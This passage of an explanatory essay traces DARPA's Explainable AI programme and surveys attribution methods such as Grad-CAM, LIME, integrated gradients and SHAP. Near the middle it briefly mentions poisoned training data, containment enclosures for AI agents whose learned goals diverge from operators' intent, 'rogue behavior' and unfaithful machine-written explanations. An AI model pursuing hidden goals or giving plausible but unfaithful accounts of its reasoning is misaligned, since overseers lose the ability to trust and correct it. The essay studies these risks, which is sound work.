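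The second strategy, interpretable models, replaces the neural network with a model whose structure people can follow. A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas worked on tractable probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees and other diagrams of branching choices. A model is tractable if a computer can work out the probabilities people ask for without an impractical amount of calculation. The team used these models to recognise activities in videos of cooking and laboratory work.

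In a simplified example, suppose the model branches on whether a knife is visible. If it is, the probability that the cook is cutting something is 0.7 with food on the board and 0.1 without. If a user asks why the system reported cutting, it can cite the knife and the food. If the cook's shoulder hides the board, and boards hold food 80 percent of the time when a knife is visible, the probability becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. Every number has a meaning, so a user who thinks 0.7 is too high can change it. The Dallas team planned to let users correct the model and add background knowledge, which comes closer than most methods to answering the sixth question. But the team also intended to combine these models with neural networks. If a neural network reports the knife, the explanation does not cover how the network recognised it.

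Model induction, the third strategy, builds a simpler, approximate model of a system's behaviour by experimenting on the system without changing it. Charles River Analytics, a company in Massachusetts, led a team that did this with a system called CAMEL. People first define concepts that matter in the task. CAMEL searches inside the network for how it represents each concept, then includes or removes the concept and records what happens to the output. It uses the results to build a model of causes and effects, which it turns into a narrative for the user. The team demonstrated CAMEL on a network that detects pedestrians and on one that plays Amidar, an Atari game. DARPA had defined model induction as treating the system as a black box, but Gunning's update calls CAMEL's approach a "grey box" because it also looks inside the network.

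Experiments can reveal mistakes that are not visible in logs. If a robot had learned to stop for people's shadows, Hayes and Shah's method would wrongly report that it stops for people. Removing the person and leaving the shadow would expose the error, but only if someone had included shadows among the concepts.

DARPA was also open to explanations with much weaker ties to the system. It suggested that developers might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, which is close to what Ehsan and colleagues later did with Frogger. This suggestion makes more sense if an explanation only has to help its user than if it has to be faithful to the system. Whether an explanation counts as good then depends on how researchers measure help.

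### How to measure help

The programme had four main measures. The examples in the last column are for an imaginary analyst.

| Measure | What the experimenter wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Does the user find the explanation clear and useful? | The analyst rates it from 1 to 7 |
| Mental model | Does the user understand the system's strengths and weaknesses, and can they predict what it will do? | The analyst guesses which of 20 new videos it will flag |
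| Task performance | Does the user do their own job better? | The analyst finds more real events in an hour |
| Appropriate trust | Does the user know when to rely on the system and when not to? | The analyst accepts correct flags and rejects false alarms |

Appropriate trust is a stricter goal than acceptance, which was the goal in Veloso's grant summary. Suppose the software flags 100 videos and 80 of the flags are correct. An analyst who accepts them all makes 80 correct decisions. If explanations help the analyst reject 15 of the 20 false alarms but also lead the analyst to reject 5 real events, the total rises to 90. Explanations that only made the analyst more confident would leave the total at 80, however satisfied the analyst was.

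The psychology team's account also allowed for explanations that lower trust. An explanation changes the user's mental model, and the user may at first trust the system too much or too little. Trust becomes appropriate as the user explores how the system behaves, especially in borderline cases and when someone tries to fool it.

Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for the experiments. Some participants would use the explainable system with an explanation for every decision, and others would use the same system without explanations. Since the model is identical, any difference between these groups comes from the explanations. In the partial condition, participants would get explanations with some elements missing, which helps identify the elements that matter. The control condition would use a state-of-the-art system that was not built to give explanations. Without this control, a team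 could show that its explanations helped people use its own system while hiding that people did better with a more accurate system that gave none.

This design carefully tests whether people benefit, but none of the four measures directly checks whether an explanation is faithful. Asking users to predict the system's behaviour comes closest. Suppose the analyst's software has learned to flag floodlights, but its explanation mentions trucks. If every loading yard in the test videos is floodlit, an analyst who believes the explanation will predict the flags perfectly. The error shows up only if the test includes trucks in daylight or a floodlit football pitch.

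The analyst's false explanation has led to correct predictions so far, so someone who cares only about the user could reply that it has done the analyst no harm. That would be reasonable if the software never ran in new conditions. But DARPA wanted explanations in autonomy because operating conditions often differ from those the systems were designed for, and because operators would use the systems for missions nobody had anticipated.

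### The assumed trade-off

DARPA told applicants that there was an "inherent tension" between a model's accuracy and its explainability. A graph in Gunning's slides placed deep learning at the top for accuracy and near the bottom for explainability. Decision trees were in the opposite corner, with other methods in between. DARPA wanted a range of options and did not expect one technique to be best at both. Someone who needed high accuracy could then use a somewhat more explainable neural network, and someone who needed a clear explanation could use a somewhat more accurate decision tree.

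The graph was an illustration. No experiment had measured these methods on a common scale of explainability. The slides label the explainability axis "notional", and Gunning and Aha use the same word for the whole graph. The claim of a trade-off also softened slightly, from "there is an inherent tension" in 2016 to "there seems to be" one in Gunning and Aha's article. Critics outside the programme rejected the trade-off as a general rule.

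The Berkeley team did measure something like it in one system. Attention spread across the whole image is hard to interpret, so Kim and colleagues trained versions of the controller under increasing pressure to concentrate on a few regions. The second column gives the controller's average error in predicting acceleration. The third gives a standard score for how closely the reasons generated by the version with the attention penalty matched those written by people.

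| Pressure to concentrate | Acceleration error (m/s²) | Match with human reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 64.2 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 68.6 |
| 100 | 2.68 | 69.5 |

Most of the improvement in the explanations came with an increase of less than 2 percent in the error. Increasing the pressure further reduced accuracy much more and improved the explanations little, and at a pressure of 1,000 the error reached 5.02. Kim and Canny had already found that adding attention to a steering network did not make it perform worse. This system did trade accuracy for better explanations, but the size of the trade-off depended on a setting that the designers could choose. The score is also a limited measure of explainability, because a sentence can resemble a human's reason without describing why the network acted as it did.

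### The managers' verdict

Gunning and Matt Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, reviewed it in *Applied AI Letters* in 2021 with the leader of the evaluation team and a technical adviser. They thought the programme had stimulated research well beyond its own teams and shown how much care experiments on explanation require. About 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies, roughly 10,800 of them without supervision, for instance through an online marketplace for small tasks.

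The managers dropped the common test problems in the original plan because they decided it was more valuable to try many approaches in many domains. The evaluators instead developed a system for scoring the studies themselves on criteria including the choice of task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. This probably improved the experiments, but it measured how well a study was designed, not how good its explanation was. Without common problems, DARPA also lost its planned way of finding out which of the eleven approaches worked best.

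The computational model of explanation proved "a bridge too far". The psychology team produced descriptive models, which helped researchers decide what to measure but could not predict whether a particular explanation would work. So developers had to run a new study whenever they changed an explanation or wanted to serve a different kind of user.

The managers concluded that there was no universal solution. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board, and the managers judged that an AI system that could adapt to such a wide range of listeners was still far beyond the state of the art. Listeners differ in how much they can use of the process that produced an output, but explanations should be equally faithful for all of them, because that process is the same whoever is asking.

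They were more optimistic about the trade-off. During the programme they had found some evidence that explainability could improve performance. They suggested that training a system to produce explanations helps by giving it extra information about the task. For example, a network trained to give "the light is red" as the reason for braking may learn to recognise traffic lights sooner than one trained only on when drivers brake. They did not expect this to hold in every case, and did not say when it would.

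The review also shows that the programme's concerns were very different from those of people who worried about advanced AI. The managers recalled the 2015 alarm about superintelligence and wrote that the "AI apocalypse" had "faded from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity". One team built a tool for inspecting poisoned training data, but the programme's typical user was an analyst or operator facing a machine that made mistakes but was not deceptive. Open Philanthropy had worried about systems that people can no longer follow. Explanations of such systems have to be reliable even when users have no good way to check them.

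### What remained by 2026

The programme's main surviving product is the Explainable AI Toolkit, a public collection of software and other resources. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, the toolkit moved from DARPA to a Defense Department programme for testing AI and now concentrates on saliency maps for computer vision. Kitware (2024), which had been part of the Berkeley team, announced a $2.2 million contract to continue work on this toolkit and on a second one for testing robustness. The intended users have changed too. xaitk-saliency's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists data scientists, researchers and software engineers as the audience for its saliency package, but not analysts or drone operators.

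DARPA returned to explanation with two programmes in 2026. *CLARA*, which invited proposals in February, combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a computer derives conclusions by explicit logical steps. It is meant to produce systems whose results people can verify through proofs with "strong logical explainability". Its approach is closest to the old strategy of building interpretable models, although CLARA also uses neural networks.

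The other programme, AI Forge, is a partnership with the US National Science Foundation that will fund university teams and give them access to leading companies' models. Its research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), still calls for explanations suited to each user's role, but it adds two demands that were not among the 2016 measures. Researchers should establish which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms behave under stress. They should also keep verifying machine-written explanations, because automation could otherwise produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much.

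DARPA's view of the danger has changed as well. Five years after the managers called the AI apocalypse a distant curiosity, the same agenda calls for secure enclosures for AI agents whose learned goals may differ from what their operators intend, including automated scientists that show "rogue behavior".

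## The view that an explanation should show which inputs mattered

An attribution method takes a network F and an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a list (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the output F(x). The saliency maps in DARPA's surviving toolkit, like the ones Selvaraj used to explain a floor number, are attributions in which the inputs are pixels.

Attribution appealed to researchers partly because it works on models that have already been trained. Kim and colleagues had to build an attention step into their driving network before training it, whereas most attribution methods need no change to the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argued that an explainer should treat every model as a black box. They reasoned that many of the best classifiers were not interpretable, and that such an explainer would let people compare explanations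 of quite different models, including ones not yet invented.

Attribution also requires no names for the network's internal parts. Hayes and Shah's robot could explain its behaviour only through predicates that programmers had written, and writing them is impractical for a system that learns directly from pixels. A heat map needs only the pixels, and the viewer recognises and names what they show.

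This kind of explanation concerns a single decision that somebody has to make. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses flu. The explanation lists sneezing and a headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare this with what they know about flu. It might be possible to describe briefly how a complex model behaves for patients similar to this one, even if no short description covers everything the model does.

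People can mean different things when they say that an input mattered. They may mean that changing it slightly would change the output, that removing it would change the output, or that it deserves a certain share of the credit for the output. An input can matter in one of these ways but not another, which is why methods for finding which inputs mattered often disagree.

### The gradient and its variants

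Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a case where the answer is obvious. If the score for a class such as "dog" were a weighted sum of the pixels,

S(I) = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ + b

then the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network does not compute a weighted sum, but very close to a particular image I₀ it behaves roughly like one, just as a curve looks straight under enough magnification. The weights of this local approximation are the slopes

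wᵢ = ∂S/∂Iᵢ, measured at I₀

and together they form the gradient of the score with respect to the image. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights. Here the program holds those weights fixed and works out how the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its slope, or the largest of the three values in a colour image. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

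Simonyan and colleagues expected the highlighted pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their network had learned only from labels such as "dog", which don't show where the dog is. With five guesses per image, it failed on 46.4 percent of the test images, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner. The team's entry from the year before, which had learned from boxes drawn by people, failed on 50.0 percent. So the maps do tend to fall on the object, which makes them useful for finding objects. But if a network recognises boats by the water around them, its map should highlight the water.

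Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, produced much sharper pictures with guided backpropagation, which changes one rule in the backward pass. Many units apply ReLU, the function that replaces negative totals with zero. When the backward signal R reaches such a unit, ordinary backpropagation lets it through only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition:

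pass R back if a > 0 and R > 0; otherwise pass back 0

where a is the unit's activation. The extra condition removes signals from units that would have lowered the output. Springenberg and colleagues point out that the result is no longer a true gradient, so the argument from the weighted sum does not carry over to it.

A more serious problem with the sharper pictures was that they barely changed with the class, so they could not explain why the network scored one class higher than another. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) showed that the guided maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical for a photograph containing both animals.

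Grad-CAM avoids this by working at a deeper layer. Image networks of this period were mostly convolutional, which means that each layer has a number of channels and each channel looks for the same pattern at every position in the image. The output of channel k is a grid of activations Aᵏ. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last layer of this kind because its channels respond to complex things such as parts of objects, while the grid still records where they are. For a class c with score yᶜ, the method computes the weight of each channel as the average gradient over the Z positions in its grid, then adds up the weighted grids:

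αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

For example, one channel might respond to striped fur and have a weight of 0.8 for "cat", while another responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −0.5. The cat's flank then gets a positive total and appears on the map for "cat". The dog's ears get a negative total, which ReLU sets to zero.

With one guess allowed per image, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM's maps were wrong for 56.5 percent of images, compared with 61.1 percent for boxes drawn from plain gradient maps of the same network. An earlier method, CAM, did about as well as Grad-CAM, but engineers had to alter and retrain the network to use it, which raised its classification error by about 3 percentage points. Grad-CAM does not require changing the network, but its maps are coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used. They therefore multiplied the maps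 by the guided backpropagation picture, which brought out details such as the stripes on a tiger cat. The combined picture has the fine detail of guided backpropagation but presumably also its weak connection to the particular class within the region that Grad-CAM selects.

### Occlusion and LIME

A gradient describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, but someone who asks whether the dog's ears mattered usually wants to know what the classifier would output without them. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered one part of a picture at a time with a patch and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The method needs no access to the network's internals, but it requires a separate run for every position of the patch and can miss inputs that matter only in combination.

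LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, hides many parts at once in random combinations. The name stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain an image, the program first divides it into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes thousands of versions with some patches greyed out and runs the model on each. For text it deletes words instead. The results give it a table of which parts were present and what the model's output was, and it fits a weighted sum g to that table by minimising

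Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f is the model, z is an altered version of the input x, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of x are present in z. D measures how far z is from x, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance, so versions close to the original count most. The program also limits the number of parts with non-zero weights, often to ten or fewer, because an explanation with hundreds of entries is hard to take in.

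Google's Inception network gave a photograph that included an acoustic guitar a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". LIME highlighted the fretboard as the evidence for "electric guitar", and Ribeiro and colleagues thought this made the mistake look reasonable. In 2016, LIME took about 10 minutes to explain one image.

A single prediction reveals little about a whole model, so they also wrote a program that picks a few cases for a person to inspect. The program counts features that appear in many explanations as important, and chooses cases that together cover as many of these features as possible without repeating each other.

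They acknowledged two limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the tint is everywhere. And if the model's behaviour is very irregular even close to the input, a weighted sum will not fit it. In an invented example of this second limit, a program scores film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and somebody wants to know why it gave 0.9 to a review containing the words "not bad".

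| Words left in the review | Program's score | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.9 | 0.675 |
| "not" only | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.275 |

If all four versions count equally, the best fit is 0.275 plus 0.35 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad". It is off by 0.225 on every version, because the meaning depends on the two words together and a weighted sum has no term for their combination. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring the error of the fit and showing it to the user, who would then at least have a warning here.

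### Axioms and integrated gradients

By 2017 there were many attribution methods, and they gave different scores for the same decision. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued that the methods could not be reliably compared by altering the pixels each one ranks highest and measuring how far the network's score falls. The altered image may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Checking whether the attributions fall on the object is no better, because the surroundings can be real evidence, as a leaf is for a butterfly. When an attribution map looks wrong, the fault may lie in the method, the network or the altered data, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found no experiment that could separate these causes.

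They decided to start from axioms, properties that any reasonable method ought to have. The most basic one is sensitivity: if an input differs from a baseline in only one feature and the network's output differs too, that feature must get a non-zero score. The baseline is a neutral input that represents the absence of anything to detect, such as a black image. The gradient fails this requirement in a network with a single input,

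f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network has one input, x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. If the input is 2 and the baseline is 0, the output has risen from 0 to 1, and only x could have caused the change. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and a gradient map would give x no importance. The same thing can happen whenever a network's confidence is so high that slightly more evidence makes no difference. Guided backpropagation fails for a similar reason.

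Two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), avoid this by dividing the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn. But Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that give the same output for every input, and both methods gave the two networks different attributions. Both methods therefore break a second axiom, implementation invariance, which requires equal attributions for networks that compute the same function.

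Integrated gradients satisfies both axioms. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points, and it can check its accuracy by comparing the sum of the attributions with F(x) − F(x′).

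Other routes from the baseline to the input would also satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a result from economics, where the same mathematics describes how to divide the cost of a shared project. Under that result, only methods that follow a path satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and two more axioms. One requires a score of zero for any input that never affects the function. The other, linearity, requires that when two networks are added together, their attributions add up too. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

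The axioms are attractive, but implementation invariance limits what the attributions can explain. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) spells out that the axiom requires attributions to ignore everything about how a model is built. A method that obeys it must therefore give the same attributions for two networks that reach the same outputs by different computations. This is sensible if the goal is only to divide credit among the inputs, but it makes the method unsuitable for finding out which computation the network carried out.

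The attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a pixel that is black in both the photograph and the baseline always gets zero, even if the network recognised a black cat by its fur. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that an image of random noise would also serve as a neutral baseline, but they preferred black partly because it can give cleaner pictures.

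They applied the method to several kinds of network. In one that grades diabetic eye disease, the scores concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions. Scores were positive around the edge of the lesions and negative inside, and they concluded that the network focused on the boundary. In a translation network, the method attributed the German word "Morgen" mostly to "morning". In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46 percent of one prediction and all other pairs for −3 percent. They wrote that they had not addressed how inputs interact or what logic the network uses.

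### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also turned to axioms, for a slightly different reason. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP, all explain a prediction with the same kind of formula,

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φₙz′ₙ

where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The methods differ only in how they choose the numbers φᵢ, and several of them make that choice by rules of thumb. Lundberg and Lee wanted a principle that would settle it, and proposed three properties:

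- Local accuracy: with all the features of the input present, the formula gives exactly the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score must not fall.

They proved that only one set of scores has all three. These are the Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953 to divide winnings among the players in a cooperative game. Add the features one at a time in some order, and give each one credit for the change in the output when it arrives. The Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all possible orders. As a formula,

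φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present.

In the film review, "not" changes the score by −0.1 if it is added first and by 0.8 if it is added after "bad", so its value is the average, 0.35. The value of "bad" is 0.05. These are the same scores as before, but the formula now starts from the model's real output for neither word, 0.5, and gives exactly the right total for the full review, 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.9. It fits less well when only one word is present, predicting 0.85 for "not" alone and 0.55 for "bad" alone, each 0.45 too high. Local accuracy guarantees the correct total for this input, but the scores may still fail to predict the effect of deleting a word.

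Lundberg and Lee named their approach SHAP. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP defines f(S) as the average output over inputs that agree with this one on the features in S. That average is hard to compute, and in practice programs often assume that the features are independent. A program that fills in missing entries from other patients' records may then combine an adult's height with a baby's weight. The number of sets is another difficulty, since 20 features already have more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore runs the model on a sample of sets and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, but it gives a set with s of the n features the weight

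(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights, the fit over all the sets gives the Shapley values. Sets with almost all or almost none of the features count most, whereas LIME gives high weight only to versions close to the original.

To support the properties they chose for SHAP, Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide credit in simple cases. In one, a sickness score was 5 with fever alone or a cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom's Shapley value is 1, because it adds 5 to the score when counted first and −3 when counted second, and the value is the average of the two. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is evidence about what people consider a fair division of credit, but it does not establish that a fair division describes what a model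 did.

The axioms did not settle how to assign credit either, because integrated gradients and Shapley values each come with a proof of uniqueness but can give different answers. One example is the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, since the output does not rise until both numbers have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective. The two proofs are compatible because the proof for integrated gradients covers methods that follow a single path, while Shapley values average over many paths.

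### Equal scores from different computations

A fire alarm could be designed to sound only when it detects both smoke and heat (AND), or when it detects either one (OR). Each input is 1 when the alarm detects it and 0 when it doesn't. In this example, both inputs go from 0 to 1 and the alarm sounds.

| Order of arrival | AND: credit to smoke | AND: credit to heat | OR: credit to smoke | OR: credit to heat |
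|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, then heat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Heat, then smoke | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores are the same, but the alarms work differently: removing the smoke silences the AND alarm but not the OR alarm. The scores are calculated correctly, since both sets satisfy every axiom, but two numbers are too few to describe how the inputs combine. Someone who has only the attributions therefore cannot predict what either alarm will do with smoke alone, which is the sort of prediction DARPA wanted users to be able to make.

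One remedy is to score combinations of inputs as well. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values cannot show whether features reinforce or duplicate each other, and describes an extension that also scores groups. In its fullest version, the AND alarm gets 0 for smoke, 0 for heat and 1 for the pair, while the OR alarm gets 1, 1 and −1, so the scores distinguish the two alarms. But an image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 50 million pairs, not counting larger groups, so the complete explanation soon becomes as hard to read as the network itself.

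### Saliency maps for agents

Game-playing programs were a natural next subject because they learn their strategy from the pixels on the screen, so nobody has written it down. The earliest maps used the plain gradient. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a network with two streams. The first estimates how good the situation is, and the second estimates how much better each action is than the alternatives. In the racing game Enduro, the map for the first stream highlighted the score display and the horizon, where new cars appear. The map for the second showed little until a car was directly ahead and the choice of action became important.

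Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of game agents generally poor. The gradient can point towards changes that make no sense in the game, such as a scatter of slightly brighter pixels. They wanted to remove information from one place without adding any. A grey square does not do this, since it has edges and a colour of its own, so they used a blur. With DARPA funding, they worked on six Atari games in which the agent sees a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. For a frame I and a location (i, j), the altered frame is

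I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

calculated pixel by pixel. A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M is a soft spot that is strongest at (i, j) and fades to zero around it, so only the area near (i, j) becomes blurred. The importance of that location is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π is the list of scores that the policy gives to the possible actions. In words, the program blurs one spot and measures how far the action scores move. It repeats this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs per frame, and the results form a map. The same agents also estimate their future reward, and a second map shows how much each blur changes that estimate.

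Greydanus and colleagues made videos of these maps and drew conclusions about strategy. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95 percent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. As the agent lined up this shot, the map showed almost nothing except its own paddle, not even the ball. They inferred that it had learned a fixed sequence of moves that exploits a predictable opponent and would not be robust against a different one. Before seeing the map, they had thought from watching it play that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. In Space Invaders, the map settled on one alien before each shot, which suggested that the agent was aiming, although from the play alone it could have been firing at random. In Breakout, a spot in the brick wall became important within a single frame and stayed important until the agent had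 tunnelled through it. They also trained agents to rely on hints planted at the top of the screen, and the maps showed that the agents were using them.

The conclusion about Pong is uncertain because the method blurs only the current frame, and these agents have a memory of earlier ones. If an agent had already worked out the ball's path from earlier frames, blurring the ball would also change its policy little, even if it had not memorised a sequence of moves. In a separate test, the team shrank the numbers in the agent's memory by 1 percent, and this affected the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. So memory matters around then, and a map of the current frame does not show its effect.

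Another objection is that a location can change the action scores without having much to do with the action chosen. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, give an example from the chess program Stockfish, which moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's own queen has no part in this plan. Removing it makes White's whole position much worse, however, so earlier methods mark it as important. Puri and colleagues start from Q(a), the program's estimate of how well each move a will turn out, and convert these estimates to relative scores:

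P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b)), summed over all moves b

If removing the queen lowers every estimate by the same amount, the relative scores stay the same and the queen gets zero. Let Δp be the fall in P for the chosen move when a piece disappears, and let D measure how much the other moves shift relative to one another. The piece's importance is

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1/(1 + D)

which is high only if the removal hurts the chosen move and leaves the ranking of the others mostly alone.

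Forty chess players solved 72 percent of puzzles with these maps, 57 percent with no map and 41 percent with maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method, so a map that highlights irrelevant pieces can be worse than none. Puri and colleagues also scored the maps by how well they matched the pieces that three experts considered important. This scoring favors maps that show an expert's reasons for a move, even if Stockfish chose it for different reasons.

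People have drawn conclusions about self-driving cars in the same way. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017) presents maps of a network called PilotNet that highlight lane markings, the lower edges of parked cars and the grass beside an unmarked road, but not the line of a crosswalk. The highlighted features are sensible things to steer by, but the method builds each map by multiplying the average activations of successive layers, without using the steering output. The map therefore shows where the network was active, which may include places that had no effect on the steering.

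### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

Atari games are still the main testing ground for saliency maps of agents, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Researchers have become more careful about what they infer from these maps, partly because *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) found that earlier papers had rarely tested their interpretations by experiment. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beylier, Selder and colleagues measured attention instead of viewing selected frames. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to score the pixels in a fixed set of frames, added up the scores for each object, and repeated this throughout training.

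In Breakout, attribution first shifted towards the ball and the paddle in all the agents, then diverged by learning algorithm. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN ended with about 60 percent of total attribution on the bricks, and those trained with A2C and PPO with about 20 percent. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the performance of the DQN and QR-DQN agents collapsed, while that of the A2C and PPO agents hardly changed. Yet QR-DQN had scored about the same in the normal game as A2C and PPO, so the difference was visible in the maps but not in the scores. Three other saliency methods gave the same pattern. To measure the difference, however, the team had to label the ball, the paddle and the bricks in advance, which gave up part of the freedom from labels that had made attribution attractive.

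Most of the newer work is on language models, where the inputs to score are the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words). *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to find which earlier tokens influence a model's next one. The method can measure their effect on a single candidate token, on the probabilities of all candidates, or on how uncertain the model is. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) applies AttnLRP, a version of LRP for language models, to prompts that ask a model to design algorithms, to learn which parts of a long prompt are worth including. SHAP remains popular because it works on any model, but *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it takes a lot of computation on long texts.

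An image classifier produces one score to explain, but a long answer such as an essay has no obvious single number. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) reports that there is no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. A model may also write out several steps before its answer, so that the answer depends on the prompt mostly through those steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) passes importance scores back through everything the model has written. If an intermediate sum accounts for 0.8 of an answer's score, and a price in the prompt accounts for half of the sum's score, the price receives 0.4 by that route.

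Attribution can also help a reader check whether an answer came from the documents in the prompt or from what the model learned in training. One method in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives each of k passages a share of the total score and counts a passage as a source if its share is at least 1/k. Because the shares add up to 1, at least one passage qualifies whenever any passage scores above zero, even if the model answered entirely from its training.

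Researchers now use the same formulas to score parts of the network itself. *Understanding RL Vision* traces the value estimate of an agent playing the video game CoinRun to a hidden layer instead of the pixels, and separates what raised the estimate from what lowered it. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares how well integrated gradients, AttnLRP and other methods find the language model components that matter for a task such as adding numbers. A high score shows that a component affected the output, but a person still has to work out what the component responds to.

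## The view that an explanation should show what a network's parts respond to

Selvaraj's heat map did not show whether the floor network had responded to a sofa, an edge or a patch of colour. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues write that saliency maps show where a network looks, and argue that researchers also need to know what it is looking for. They and other vision researchers studied the units inside the network and worked out what activates each one.

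Neuroscientists had already studied what individual brain cells respond to. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) recounts that in the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded to edges. The simplest equivalent for a network is to run it on a large collection of photographs and pick out those that activate a unit most. But if they all show a dog on grass, the unit could be detecting dogs or grass, and the collection may not contain a picture of one without the other. A program can avoid this problem by generating an image from scratch and adding only what raises the unit's activation.

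### Generating an image for a unit

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, called this activation maximization. Their program works as follows:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network on it and compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels.
3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
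4. Rescale the image to a fixed length.
5. Repeat until the activation stops rising by much.

In symbols, the program looks for

x* = the x that maximizes a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

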